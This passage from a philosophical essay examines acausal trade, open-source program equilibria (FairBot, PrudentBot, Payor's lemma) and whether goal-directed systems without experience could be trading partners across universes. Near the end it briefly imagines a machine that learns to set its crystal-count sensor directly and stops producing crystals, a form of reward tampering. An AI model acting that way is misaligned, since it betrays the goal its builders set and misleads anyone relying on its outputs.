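FairBot as described would have to check infinitely many proofs before stopping, so no computer could run it. Critch limits the search to proofs below a certain length and proves a version of Löb's theorem that applies to this limited search. FairBot then cooperates with itself if the limit is high enough. Two differently written programs with different limits also cooperate with each other, as long as both limits are high enough and each program cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other will.

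A simpler argument, based on a result by James Payor, works for whole groups. *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* (Critch, 2023) explains it in terms of trust. A group is trustworthy if a proof that all its members will cooperate would lead them all to cooperate. The argument assumes that the members cooperate if they can prove that the group is trustworthy.

If everyone cooperates, the group is automatically trustworthy. So a proof that everyone will cooperate would also give a proof that the group is trustworthy, and by the members' rule, everyone would then cooperate. Trustworthiness means exactly that a proof of cooperation would lead to cooperation, so the members have proved that the group is trustworthy, and they cooperate. The argument needs no self-referential sentence like S. *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* puts its length at about 6 lines of logic, compared with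 about 18 for an argument that first proves Löb's theorem.

### PrudentBot and the common cold

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates whatever its opponent does. This wastes resources, for the same reason that the queen shouldn't pay a king who would make paperclips anyway. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that the other program cooperates with it and defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against CooperateBot.

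The second proof, that FairBot defects against DefectBot, needs a slightly stronger system because it has to rule out FairBot finding a false proof that DefectBot cooperates. This requires assuming that arithmetic is consistent, which arithmetic cannot prove about itself if it is consistent.

Barasz and colleagues use an example to defend PrudentBot's defection against programs that always cooperate. Someone with a cold can stay at home or go out and infect people. The virus could mutate and put her in hospital, but it almost certainly won't. If mutating counts as defecting, this is a prisoner's dilemma in which the virus cooperates, yet nobody thinks she should infect her friends in return. The example matters more when the partners are unconscious, since a universe may contain many paperclips or crystals because of its physics, regardless of what anyone elsewhere did. An agent elsewhere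 who values those things then need not do anything in return for them.

Oesterheld is less sure that one should always defect against CooperateBot. A player might choose at random between submitting CooperateBot and submitting a program that cooperates only with programs that cooperate with CooperateBot. A program that defects against CooperateBot would then lose the second program's cooperation. And a program that seems to face CooperateBot may be running inside another program's simulation.

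### Simulation with a way out

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) repairs the simulation approach by giving the program a random chance to stop simulating. This program, the ε-grounded FairBot, cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move. When two such programs play each other, each level of simulation has a chance of stopping, so eventually one level cooperates outright and every level above copies it. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

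If ε is 1%, the programs go through 99 nested simulations on average. Filan finds this wasteful, and Oesterheld largely agrees, although he thinks a clever compiler could recognise the pattern and skip to the answer. Because of the random exit, a king who always defects against this program expects 103 units instead of 100, which is still far less than the 300 he would get by cooperating. Defecting would give him more only if ε were above two thirds.

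| Program | Against its own copy | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |
| FairBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |
| PrudentBot | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |
| ε-grounded FairBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates with probability ε |

Oesterheld later showed that FairBot, PrudentBot and the ε-grounded FairBot all cooperate with one another, although this requires PrudentBot to cooperate occasionally with DefectBot. CliqueBot cooperates with none of them. The cooperation among the first three suggests that civilisations that cannot agree on a method in advance might still cooperate, even if one relies on proof and the other on simulation.

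Settling the terms of the bargain is harder. Programs like CliqueBot can support almost any outcome that both players prefer to mutual defection, including one in which the queen always cooperates and gets 180 units while the king cooperates 60% of the time and gets 340. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) proves that programs relying on simulation cannot reach some of these outcomes unless they share a source of randomness. Two separate universes have no obvious source to share, though plain mutual cooperation does not require one.

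### What the programs show about partners without experience

The proofs of cooperation use only the programs' text, what the programs can prove or simulate, and what they output. Few people would attribute experience to a search through a list of proofs. So two parties can make their cooperation depend on each other's, and protect themselves from exploitation, although neither feels anything. The bounded programs are stronger evidence for this than the monarchs, because we could in principle build and run the programs, whereas we only stipulated that the monarchs could reason without experience.

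But the payoffs, whether paperclips or staples, go to the players who submit the programs, not to the programs themselves. Filan remarks that CliqueBot doesn't calculate expected utility, because its programmer simply wrote in the rule it follows. The results therefore show that conditional cooperation doesn't require experience, but they leave open whether something without experience can have goals that cooperation would serve.

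They also do not show that rational agents would cooperate in a one-shot dilemma. Barasz and colleagues answer that question with "no, not yet", because the perfectly reliable exchange of code is artificial and the computations might be impossibly long. They claim only to have shown that such cooperation is possible.

Exchanging code also makes cooperation easier for a causal theorist to accept. Critch imagines two FairBots on computers in separate rooms, printing their answers at the same moment. Neither printout affects the other, so the usual causal argument for defecting seems to apply. He replies that defecting would be incoherent, because a FairBot cannot defect if the other has correctly proved that it will cooperate. A causal queen choosing which program to submit does not face this difficulty. The king's program will read hers, so her choice affects what his program does, which gives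 her a causal reason to submit FairBot. Universes do not submit programs to each other, so program equilibrium by itself seems unable to persuade a causal theorist to trade with another universe.

### When nobody supplies the code

In separate universes, each side would have to infer how the other decides. The queen would start from a theory of which universes exist and what physics they have, work out what kinds of machine arise in them, and estimate how those machines make choices. The king would have to reason about her in the same way. At best, she would have a long list of possible kings with a probability for each, and a proof about one of them might not apply to the rest.

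Cooperation through Löb's theorem can easily fail under this sort of uncertainty. *Comparing Payor & Löb* calls it "very fragile", because a difference in strength between the programs' proof systems can determine whether they cooperate. Even having the other program's code might not be enough. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* says it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network, and an unconscious civilisation could easily run on software that is just as opaque.

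Filan therefore reads the work on proofs as a model of agents who have good beliefs about each other, whether or not they can prove those beliefs. Oesterheld agrees, but adds that the model still differs somewhat from how such cooperation would actually work. If this reading is right, a probability estimate can replace the proof.

The monarchs' payoffs show how accurate that estimate would have to be. Suppose the king cooperates if and only if he predicts that the queen will, and his prediction is right with probability *a* whatever she does. He cooperates with probability *a* if she cooperates and 1 − *a* if she defects, a difference of 2*a* − 1. As before, a queen who follows EDT needs this difference to exceed one third, so the king must be right more than two thirds of the time. If only half of the possible kings make predictions, and the rest ignore her, the difference is halved. Cooperating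 then leaves her 20 units better off than defecting if the predictions are right 90% of the time, but 10 units worse off if they are right 80% of the time.

### Heinen's argument that the trade is impossible

In a speculative 2018 blog post, Scott Alexander describes AIs in separate universes that simulate one another and agree to adopt compromise values. Heinen (2022) responds in *Universes Out of Sync* that acausal trade cannot work, whether the simulations are perfect or imperfect.

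Heinen argues that acausal trade cannot rely on perfect simulations. A perfect simulation of a universe is qualitatively identical to a real universe, and real universes cannot communicate with each other. So an AI cannot communicate with its own perfect simulation of another universe. This rules out observing the simulation, which acausal trade requires the AI to do.

The argument fails because communicating with a universe depends on having a causal path to it, not on what the universe is like. No such path connects two separate universes, however similar they are. A simulation runs on its host's computer, so the host can observe it even if it is a perfect copy of a universe the host cannot reach.

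FairBot never runs its opponent, so it also shows that the trade does not require a simulation to observe. Heinen's better point is that whatever happens in the simulation would influence the host and change its course. A partner simulating the host perfectly would have to include that influence, and therefore the host's simulation of the partner. This is the regress again, and it rules out simulating everything in full detail. A finite proof or a random exit avoids the regress.

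Heinen objects to imperfect simulations because small errors grow. Over a long period, the simulated universe and the real one diverge, and neither side can detect this. A simple intelligence would also lag behind when simulating a more complex one. The parties would need a limit on complexity, but they could agree on one only through acausal trade, which the limit was meant to make possible.

Traders only have to predict certain decisions, so they can tolerate drift that would be a serious problem if they had to reproduce each other's entire history. For example, one can predict what a pocket calculator will display for 507 divided by 13 without tracking its atoms, and the answer does not drift over time. The two-thirds threshold also leaves room for some error. As for the ceiling, Critch's fair programs can have very different search limits, as long as both are high enough.

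But Heinen is right that a simple agent cannot predict everything. Barasz and colleagues describe opponents that respond slowly. Any program of FairBot's general type that defects against DefectBot will fail to cooperate with some of these opponents because they respond too slowly. A more complex civilisation that wanted to trade might have to make its decision about trading in a way that simpler civilisations could follow.

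Heinen also objects to Alexander's assumption that everything, including consciousness, is mathematical. We don't understand consciousness well enough to say that, and if it isn't true, perhaps no computation could predict a conscious being. This would make the machines easier to predict than we are. People might be able to work out what the crystal-makers would do while the crystal-makers failed to work out what people would do, so the trade could fail because of the consciousness on our side. (A proof about a person's decision would also avoid any risk that a detailed simulation of her was itself conscious.)

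### Nobody ever checks

Heinen's remark that drift would go undetected points to a more general objection. In ordinary trade, buyers inspect the goods and stop dealing with anyone who cheats them. But the queen will never see the king's paperclips, and nothing will happen to him if he makes none. In the program game, each program reads the other's code before acting, and the rules guarantee that this is the code that runs, but the monarchs have no such guarantee.

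Cooperation can work without a later check. FairBot cooperates before it sees what the other program does, and it can't retaliate because it plays only once. Similarly, if the king intends to cheat, the queen will know from her model of him, provided the model is accurate.

The queen cannot find out whether her model is accurate. A merchant who misjudges a partner loses money and learns from it, but she would get no such feedback even if she were wrong about every king in every universe. She could test her methods in her own universe by predicting how machines behave from their designs, or from the conditions in which they arose, but this would not test her assumptions about which universes exist.

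One response is for the queen to ask what a very broad class of civilisations would agree to, given that the others are asking the same question, and to act on the answer. She would not need a detailed model of any of them, so she could avoid computationally demanding nested simulations, and many civilisations could reciprocate at once. On this view, the likely result is a set of general norms, such as not interfering with others without their consent. An exchange of forests for crystals would be of minor importance at most.

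Her errors about individual civilisations would matter less under this approach because they would tend to cancel out, but errors about the whole class would remain. For example, if most civilisations give way to machines with arbitrary goals, norms that seem natural to people could be a poor guide to what the members of the class would accept.

Payor's lemma is a natural model for this kind of reasoning, because each member checks a property of the whole group. But it assumes that the members' rules ensure that everyone cooperates once the group is proved trustworthy. In a large multiverse some civilisations surely follow other rules and defect, so the statement that everyone cooperates is false and no sound system can prove it. The civilisations would need a version of the lemma that requires only that many of them probably cooperate. The wiki entry *Payor's Lemma* describes a possible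 version that allows for uncertainty, which would be useful "if it works out".

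## Planners without experience, and selection without planners

The programs in these games work for whoever submitted them, so they can't show whether a universe without experience could contain goals of its own. Two imaginary universes, both without experience, make that easier to test. The first has engineers who plan bridges, argue about the designs and build whichever one wins. They want crystals, and could easily plant forests if they had a reason to. The second has no planners, though it may already have more forests than the engineers will ever plant. Moss-like growths copy themselves and compete for light, chemical cycles keep the oceans at a steady temperature, and fixed rules govern everything else.

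People on Earth who like forests seem at first to have somebody to trade with in the engineers' universe and nobody in the moss universe. Neither universe contains experience, so something else must explain the difference. Many philosophers would call it functional, meaning that it lies in how the parts of a system affect one another and the system's behaviour.

### Choice as a computation

In *Good and Real* (2006), Drescher distinguishes situation-action machinery from prediction-value machinery. Dennett explains the difference in *Pulling Our Own Strings*, an interview with *Reason*. A situation-action machine follows rules such as "in situation X, do A", like a person who looks up every important decision on a list in his wallet without knowing the reason for any entry. A machine with prediction-value machinery, also called a choice machine, predicts what would happen if it took each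 available action and picks one according to how much it values the likely result.

Drescher's 2009 talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation* uses the example of a creature in a virtual world with fruit on its right and a cliff on its left. Its program computes that it would get the fruit if it moved right and fall if it moved left. It assigns positive utility to fruit and negative utility to falling, so it moves right. The rules of the virtual world determine this move in advance, along with everything else in that world. Drescher argues that the creature still chooses, because choosing is a kind of computation. A computer likewise adds up a list of numbers even though their total is already determined.

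Nothing in the example depends on the creature enjoying the fruit. The number that its program assigns to fruit does all the work.

Dennett's interview also suggests how a planner could be built from parts that don't plan. A clever inner agent can be split into a team of less clever ones, and each of those split again, until a single neuron can do each job. But Dennett holds that a being that functioned exactly as a conscious person does would be conscious, which rules out a universe of exact zombies. The engineers should therefore be only zombie-like, able to plan, argue and build but lacking whatever gives rise to experience in people.

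### The intentional stance

Dennett's best-known account of goals is the intentional stance, which he introduced in 1971 and developed in a 1987 book of that name. To take the stance is to predict what a system will do by treating it as an agent with beliefs and desires. In practice, it is easier to predict a chess computer's next move by assuming that it wants to win and knows the rules, and then looking for the best move, than by calculating the move from the physics of the circuits or the design of the program. Dennett holds that any system whose behaviour the stance predicts reliably and in detail has beliefs and desires, and that this is all it means to have them. One can also say that a lectern wants to stay where it is, but this predicts nothing that one didn't already know.

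The engineers pass this test easily. If a flood carried away their steel, an observer who knew what they wanted could predict that they would look for more or switch to timber. Predicting this from only the positions of their atoms would be hopelessly difficult.

Dennett's and Drescher's accounts both allow for goals without experience. Drescher distinguishes systems by their internal machinery, while Dennett tests how well one can predict a system from outside. The two accounts classify the engineers the same way but differ on a lookup table.

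### The case that wanting requires consciousness

Other philosophers think such accounts describe something that only resembles wanting. John Searle pointed out that we call a lawn thirsty without believing it wants water. He called this "as-if" intentionality. Intentionality is the property of being about something, as a belief can be about a bridge.

In the early 1990s, Searle defended the connection principle, according to which an unconscious state can be a genuine belief or desire only if it could in principle become conscious. He argued that people always think of a thing under some aspect. A woman who has never studied chemistry, for example, may want water without wanting H2O. Searle claimed that only consciousness determines under which aspect she wants the liquid, and that no facts about her behaviour or brain cells, described from outside, can do so. On this view, an unconscious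 desire is a brain state that can produce a conscious one. The engineers have no states that can do this, so they have no desires.

Terence Horgan, John Tienson and Uriah Kriegel defend a related view called phenomenal intentionality, on which experience is the basic source of aboutness. One argument for it borrows an example from W. V. Quine. Everything a speaker does with the word "rabbit" fits both the theory that she means rabbits and the theory that she means undetached parts of rabbits, because wherever one is present, so is the other. Yet she clearly means rabbits. If neither her behaviour nor her internal wiring makes this true, perhaps the experience of thinking about rabbits does. In that case the engineers' drawings would not definitely be about bridges. Declan Smithies similarly traces all justification for belief to consciousness, which would leave the engineers with no good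 reason to believe that a river is deep.

Functionalists have a good answer to the example about water. A woman who wants water and knows no chemistry will walk past a bottle labelled "H2O", so her behaviour does show that she wants it as water rather than as H2O. A planning system that stored "water" and "H2O" as separate entries could pass over the same bottle.

The rabbit example is harder because no label separates a rabbit from its undetached parts. Dennett accepts that a person's meaning is indeterminate in this way too, and denies that anything further could settle it. Functionalists can also ask how an experience would settle it. If a speaker can't say what difference in experience would make her mean rabbits and not their parts, appealing to experience doesn't explain what settles her meaning.

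Another reply, from psychology, is that theories of vision and grammar attribute to people much unconscious information that could never become conscious. Searle responded that these theories describe only brain processes, with nothing mental about them. Many psychologists would find this hard to accept, because their explanations depend on what these unconscious states represent.

The functionalist replies seem strong enough to cast doubt on the claim that the engineers lack desires, but they do not refute the idea that experience adds something to meaning.

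### Whether the trade needs real desires

Suppose Searle was right and the engineers want nothing. Their planning machinery still gives higher scores to outcomes with more crystals and selects actions by their expected scores. We can say that such a system "quasi-wants" whatever it scores highly. If we replace "wants" with "quasi-wants" throughout the case of the two monarchs, the amounts of steel and the threshold of one third stay the same. The people on Earth would still get real forests, even though the system planting them only quasi-wants crystals.

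So the trade argument doesn't seem to require a partner with genuine desires, only one whose behaviour depends, through a model or shared reasoning, on what the people would do. Oesterheld doesn't go this far. The claim might seem to conflict with his rule that an act is no evidence about agents who don't know or care about the reason for it, because on Searle's view the engineers, strictly speaking, don't know or care about anything.

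Oesterheld's example of the bandages shows that the rule works for reasons in a functional sense. If we found out that Bob was a zombie, we would still expect him to bandage the arm he had hurt, as Anna did. We would expect this because something in Bob registers the bleeding and selects actions that stop it.

A defender of phenomenal intentionality might say that if the engineers' plans are not definitely about crystals, it is also unclear what people should make for them in return. But a difference that doesn't affect the engineers' scoring can't change what they decide. If crystals and undetached parts of crystals score the same, people can ignore the distinction too. If crystals and glass imitations score differently, that is a functional fact people could in principle discover.

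If the engineers have no real desires, having crystals wouldn't make them better off in any ordinary sense, so the exchange would hardly be one of mutual gain. It would be closer to people taking advantage of a regularity in how a complicated mechanism works. Whether such beings matter morally is a separate question, and people would have just as good a reason to make crystals either way.

### A thermostat

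If quasi-wanting is enough, very simple systems might be partners too. The oceans in the moss universe regulate their temperature much as a thermostat regulates a room's, through chemical reactions that warm them when they cool and cool them when they warm.

Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* contrasts a woodpecker hunting for grubs, which is a goal-directed system, with a pendulum returning to rest, which isn't. Theorists of feedback control say, roughly, that a goal-directed system tends to seek or maintain some identifiable goal. This doesn't obviously exclude the pendulum, which also tends towards a particular state. Marvin Minsky's *Difference-Engines* gives stricter conditions for a machine to seem to have a goal, based on work that Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon began in the late 1950s. The machine must contain a description of a "desired" situation and parts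 that respond to differences between that description and the actual situation. A household thermostat arguably qualifies, because the setting on its dial describes a temperature.

Acausal trade requires an agent that can accept a worse outcome in one place in return for a better one elsewhere. In *Evaluative Cognition*, John Pollock says that an agent uses its values in two ways. It uses them to choose goals, which are kinds of situation that it values and believes may not come about unless it intervenes. It also uses them to judge plans, because a plan that achieves the goal may have drawbacks and side effects. A thermostat has a setting but nothing to weigh against it, so it can't accept a colder room here in return for two warm rooms elsewhere.

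It is also hard to say what a correlation between a person and a thermostat would mean. Oesterheld compares finding which acts correlate to finding the maxim behind an act in Kant's ethics, meaning the general rule the person is acting on. With Anna and Bob, the purpose of stopping the bleeding shows which acts correspond. A heater switching on could correspond to a person cooperating or refusing, and nothing about the thermostat makes either answer more plausible.

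A person can't make a policy rational by deciding that it suits her, just as the queen couldn't decide that everyone should make paperclips. Oesterheld makes this point under the heading "Your back is not mine", using a player called Dennis who wants the rational policy to be "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". Another player, Dana, who reasons as he does, will make the same exception for Dana. Dennis's choice doesn't have even this unwelcome correlation with a thermostat's behavior, because nothing in a thermostat corresponds to asking what would be best for oneself.

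Information would also remove any correlation, as the postal worker's predictions did in the donation game. If a person knows that the heater switches on below 20 degrees, and knows how cold the room is, she can learn nothing more from her own choice about what the heater will do.

### Correlation through a common cause

A person's generosity might still correlate with something useful in the moss universe. Suppose universes come in pairs, and each pair shares a physical constant that controls how much carbon its stars make. Half of the pairs have plenty of carbon. In those pairs, 80% of moss universes have forests, and 80% of the civilisations in the partner universes are generous to moss, because plentiful food has made them easygoing. In the other pairs, both figures are 20%. Given the amount of carbon, forests and generosity are independent.

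| | Forests opposite a generous civilisation | Forests opposite an ungenerous one |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon plentiful | 80% | 80% |
| Carbon scarce | 20% | 20% |
| All pairs together | 68% | 32% |

Someone who knew only the bottom row would find a difference of 0.36, which is just enough to justify cooperation at the monarchs' payoffs. She might fill her planet with moss in the hope of forests elsewhere. But if she measured the carbon around her, she would find that her generosity made no difference to the probability of forests.

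This has the same structure as the gum and throat abscess case, a medical Newcomb problem. Oesterheld suggests viewing the correlation between similar reasoners as logical instead, since their conclusions follow from a shared procedure. Agents who follow timeless decision theory, or the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's variant of CDT, treat the two kinds of correlation differently and would not give up moss for forests.

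An evidential reasoner who couldn't measure the carbon could use Oesterheld's reply about the gum. The civilisations in the statistics were generous because they were well fed. Her generosity would come from an evidential calculation, so it would be little evidence about carbon. In Oesterheld's comparison, wet grass is no evidence of rain if we know that a sprinkler has watered the lawn. This defence is weaker if plentiful carbon also makes people more likely to accept evidential arguments. Anyone relying on EDT would have to consider that possibility, but an FDT reasoner wouldn't, because the forests are not the output of anyone's decision procedure.

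Some correlations with lifeless things are real, however. In an example from Drescher's talk, he wants the universe to have been in a state a billion years ago that would lead to his right hand being up now. He raises his hand, and the universe was in such a state. His act didn't cause the past, but he argues that in a deterministic universe he has as much choice about this fact as about his hand. The example involves no other agent, so a fact can depend on a person's choice without anyone else choosing anything.

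But Drescher isn't trading with the past, because a trade needs a partner whose action depends on whether the other party serves its goals. He gets what he wants by raising his hand, and nothing in the earlier universe required him to do something for it first.

### An evolving population

The moss is a better candidate than the thermostat. Natural selection has fitted it to its surroundings so well that biologists might say its leaves are for catching light. Its behaviour also changes in response to results over many generations. One could imagine people on Earth spreading moss, which is the apparent goal of its behaviour, and hoping that it grows into forests in return.

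Selection acts only on results in the moss's own universe, though. Suppose some strain did put extra energy into growing trees for the sake of distant people who spread moss. The extra moss on Earth would leave no descendants in the strain's universe, and growing the trees would use energy, so the strain's competitors would outgrow it. Selection can produce cooperation between neighbours who meet repeatedly, because they can return each other's favours. It can't reward a favour to another universe, so it can't adapt a population to partners there. This follows from the meaning of "causally disconnected" and doesn't depend on the details of biology.

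Oesterheld would exclude the moss because it doesn't cooperate for superrational reasons, not because it can't help people. He is willing to help civilisations that can do nothing for anyone on Earth. He argues that superrational cooperators lose nothing by helping only each other, because each knows she will still be among those helped if others follow the same policy. This standard would include a poor civilisation of engineers with nothing to offer, but not moss that has covered a planet with forests. People who want those forests can enjoy the thought of them without helping the moss.

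The moss universe may eventually contain planners. Drescher expects natural selection to produce creatures that choose by predicting results, if the world is large enough for sufficiently intelligent creatures to evolve, because this helps them achieve their goals. Prediction would probably help most in a varied environment, where a creature has many possible actions with different drawbacks. Selection would favour it for finding food or avoiding predators. But a creature that could work out what would happen if it climbed a tree might eventually consider what similar creatures elsewhere would do, and evolution would then have produced possible trading partners as a side effect.

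### A lookup table

Now suppose the engineers, before dying out, leave behind an enormous table that lists every sequence of observations they could have made and the action they would have taken in response to each. A simple mechanism finds the current sequence in the table and performs the corresponding action, so bridges continue to be built as before.

In 1981 Ned Block described a table of this kind that could hold a conversation indistinguishable from a human one, and he judged it to have about as much intelligence as a toaster. The two functional accounts classify such a table differently. Its behavior is as predictable from the intentional stance as the engineers' was, so by Dennett's test it seems to have the same goals. By Drescher's distinction, though, it is a situation-action machine, because it never computes what would happen if it acted differently.

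One response is that no such table could exist. Descartes, in a passage Hubert Dreyfus quotes in *What Computers Can't Do*, doubted that a machine could imitate human reason if it needed a separate arrangement of parts for every action, because it would need too many. A table that covers 20 yes-or-no observations has to distinguish about a million sequences. One that covers 300 has to distinguish about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Dennett dismissed Block's machine on similar grounds. The objection is fair in a debate about real computers, but it is weaker here because another universe might have much more room.

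Whether people have a reason to make crystals for the table depends mainly on where its entries came from.

If the engineers filled in the table by thinking through each case, some entries will record what they decided about distant partners. If they reasoned about such cases much as people do, a person's choice is as good evidence about those entries as it would have been about the engineers' choices when they were alive. Under FDT, too, each of those entries is an output of the shared decision procedure, which ran earlier. The forests get planted and the trade works, but it is more natural to call the engineers the partner, because the table only carries out their decisions, like the executor of a will.

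If the table formed by accident, as some tables presumably would in an infinite universe, the person has no such reason. For every accidental table with "plant a forest" in the relevant place, there will be others with something else there, and her decision to make crystals doesn't make the forest entry any more likely. Even if the table had matched the engineers' behaviour a million times, she would have no assurance about the next entry, because the matches were accidental.

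Two physically identical tables could therefore give a person different reasons to act if the tables have different histories. Answer sheets are similar. Before anyone looks at the answers, a sheet filled in by a competent student, unlike one filled in at random, is good evidence of what another competent student will write, even though the two sheets could turn out to contain the same answers.

In the game where programs read each other, a table's origin matters much less. A table could list every possible opponent with the right reply to each (more than 10³⁰¹ entries for opponents up to 1,000 bits long), and a player who had read it would have good reason to submit a program that gets a favorable reply. But in separate universes, the table doesn't have its opponent's program as input. It can store the conclusion that people probably exist elsewhere, along with conclusions about how they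 decide, but unless these are right by luck, something must have inferred them from local evidence.

The borderline case is a table that formed by accident but that a person somehow knows to match her own choice, whatever she chooses. Under EDT, this knowledge seems to give her enough reason to cooperate, since her cooperating would be strong evidence that the table cooperates too. Under FDT, the answer depends on whether a table that nobody computed counts as running her decision procedure. One could argue that it does because it gives the right output for every input, or that it doesn't because it performs none of the steps. A large multiverse might contain such tables, but it is hard to see how anyone could learn that she was matched with one.

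### What a partner needs

The comparison supports a short list of capacities. A trading partner needs:

- **A world model.** It must represent how things are, including places that it can't observe. The thermostat registers one temperature in one place.
- **Preferences over outcomes.** It must be able to rank states of the world and accept less of one thing for more of another.
- **A choice that depends on reasoning about other agents.** The moss lacks this even when it grows exactly the forests that people want.
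- **A stable policy.** It must still do its part when the moment comes, although nobody in the other universe will ever check.

The engineers have the first three capacities and could have the fourth, and none of the four is defined in terms of experience. Searle and defenders of phenomenal intentionality would deny that the engineers have real beliefs or preferences, but the trade requires only the functional versions.

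Another objection to the list comes from biology. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama ground goals in the self-maintenance of autonomous systems, such as organisms. Their minimal requirements for genuinely purposeful behaviour include starting an action in relation to a goal and compensating for disturbances while carrying it out. Engineers who repaired their own bodies might qualify, but a planning computer that depended on others for its upkeep might not. This may be a good account of what makes an organism's goals its own, but it is less clear why it would matter to someone hoping for forests, since the computer could reason about her as well as the engineers could.

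How much reasoning a partner needs is also unsettled. The table shows that the reasoning can have happened in the past. Drescher's argument for cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma assumes that both players are perfectly rational and know this about each other. He hoped that a weaker link between less rational players would still be enough to justify cooperating, but in 2009 he knew of no satisfactory treatment of this. Real engineers are presumably less rational than his ideal players but more rational than a thermostat.

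The stability condition is the most controversial, because it may require acts that look irrational when the time comes. Drescher illustrates this with a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts a million dollars in the larger box only if a simulation shows that the player, on seeing the money there, would take only that box. Drescher argues that a player who sees the million should still leave the thousand dollars in the other box, since a player who would take both never gets to see the million. He admits the advice is shockingly counterintuitive, and a causal theorist would take both boxes.

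Drescher extends the argument to people who already know that others have cooperated with them. Engineers who had proved to their own satisfaction that people were making crystals would be in the same position, since stopping their forestry programme would save them effort and destroy no crystals. But people who had accurately predicted that the engineers would stop would not have made the crystals. The policy of responding to others has to be stable, because an agent that planted forests unconditionally would, like CooperateBot, give nobody a reason to trade.

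## Partners whose values cannot be served or cannot be known

The engineers could have all four of these capacities and still have no use for anything people can do. Oesterheld imagines such a partner, the Namuhs, an intelligent species in an unreachable part of the multiverse. They have art, trade, science and humour, and think about problems like Newcomb's far more readily than people do. But they are Namuh-centrists, who care only about things that involve fellow Namuhs. They don't care about the suffering of other species, or even about simulated Namuhs. People can't make real Namuhs, because Namuh bodies need slightly different laws of physics.

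The Namuhs' skill in decision theory would give them no reason to help people, even if their decisions were perfectly correlated with people's. An agent uses a decision theory to work out when to do a favour in the hope of getting one back, and people have no favours to offer the Namuhs.

Oesterheld concludes that it does not matter whether the Namuhs reason as we do, but his own view that favours need not be mutual suggests an exception. A third civilisation, whose physics allows Namuhs, might be able to help them, and the Namuhs might then help people as part of the wider arrangement. People still could not help the Namuhs, but it would matter that the Namuhs reasoned as people do.

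The advanced math maximizers, another of his inventions, want something that could exist in our universe, but people are too weak to provide it. They want new and interesting mathematical knowledge. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be worth a great deal to them, and the three-billionth digit of π almost nothing. Once any of them knows a result, repeating it elsewhere adds no value. They are also the best mathematicians in the multiverse, so they will presumably find anything that people could prove. (He assumes a finite universe, because in an infinite one some mind that arose by chance might already know every theorem.)

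In ordinary trade, a weaker partner can still be useful. A surgeon may hire a bookkeeper to save time, even if she keeps better books herself. The math maximizers can't hand over their duller problems this way, because they can't tell people which ones they have left undone.

### A number in a register

An unconscious counterpart of the Namuhs is easy to design. One example is a machine whose only goal is a high number in one particular register, a small piece of hardware in its own memory. The machine has a detailed model of the world, plans well, and guards against anything that might reset the register. People could fill the solar system with other registers holding enormous numbers without advancing its goal, because the goal concerns only that one register.

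A second machine values a high number in any register of that design, wherever the register is. People could easily build such registers, so only the second machine is a possible partner, even though neither machine feels anything and both may use the same decision theory.

An agent with no feelings of its own to care about can still be self-regarding. The first machine cares about its register, and a zombie hedonist would spend her life pursuing whatever inner state functions as pleasure in her, just as her conscious twin pursues pleasure. Nothing that people did in another universe would be of use to the machine or the zombie.

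Yudkowsky describes two minds in *Value is Fragile*. The first pursues the feelings that people most enjoy, but not the things those feelings are about. It feels as if it has made an important discovery or helped a friend when it has done neither. The second has every human value except the value of experience, and makes real discoveries that nobody enjoys. Yudkowsky isn't sure that the second mind is possible, and thinks that a universe with nobody to witness it might as well not exist. The second, unconscious mind would be the better trading partner, since people could make discoveries on its behalf but couldn't give the first mind the feelings it pursues.

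An outsider could find it hard to tell which kind of machine it was dealing with. Suppose the crystal-makers count their crystals with a sensor. A machine whose goal is crystals and a machine whose goal is a high reading would build the same factories, as long as making crystals was the only way to raise the reading. If the second machine learned to set the reading directly, it would stop making crystals. An outsider who had inferred its goal from its factories would mistake it for a good partner.

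Self-regarding values don't always prevent trade, because agents can differ in what they count as themselves. A commenter in the forum discussion *Help me understand how do multiverse acausal trades work* suggests that beings who want to outlive their universe might accept being continued in another one. A host there could do this with a tiny share of its resources, even if its values were different. If the first machine regarded an exact copy of itself as itself, people could build the copy and set its register as high as they liked. This kind of trade wouldn't work with the Namuhs, because they don't care about simulations.

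### Rules and borders

For a similar reason, people cannot trade with agents that purely follow rules. Suppose a machine's only rule is never to dismantle a moon. If the rule concerns only its own conduct, nothing people do will help it obey. But if it wants as few moons as possible to be lost anywhere, people can help by leaving theirs alone.

Oesterheld thinks that most people's values include at least some concern for results. In the survey of philosophers he cites, 23.6% described their ethics as consequentialist, which means judging acts by their results, and 44.1% favoured an ethics of duty or virtue. Yet 68.2% said they would pull the switch in the original trolley problem, killing one person to save five. People who refuse to kill usually also want fewer murders in general. A designer could give a machine only rules, without any concern for results, so pure rule-followers may be more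 common among machines than among people.

Other agents care about outcomes, but only nearby ones. Most people in rich countries would rescue a child from a nearby pond but give relatively little to help children far away. Some agents may care about nothing outside their own universe, either because they are egoists or because other universes seem absurd to them. Not knowing about other universes is less of an obstacle than not caring about them, since Oesterheld's scheme doesn't require that knowledge of the agents people help.

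Natural selection can't reward concern for other universes, just as it couldn't reward the moss for growing trees for them. A commenter in *Help me understand how do multiverse acausal trades work* replies that people can care about a spaceship that has crossed an event horizon, a boundary that no signal can cross back over, even though the ship's fate can't affect their reproduction either. A designed machine might have no settled attitude toward other universes, because an instruction to turn matter into crystals doesn't specify whether crystals there count.

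| What the machine wants | Can people in another universe help? |
|---|---|
| A high number in its own register | No |
| High numbers in registers of that design anywhere | Yes |
| Never to dismantle a moon itself | No |
| As few dismantled moons as possible anywhere | Yes |
| Crystals in its own universe | No |
| Crystals anywhere | Yes |

### Estimating distant values

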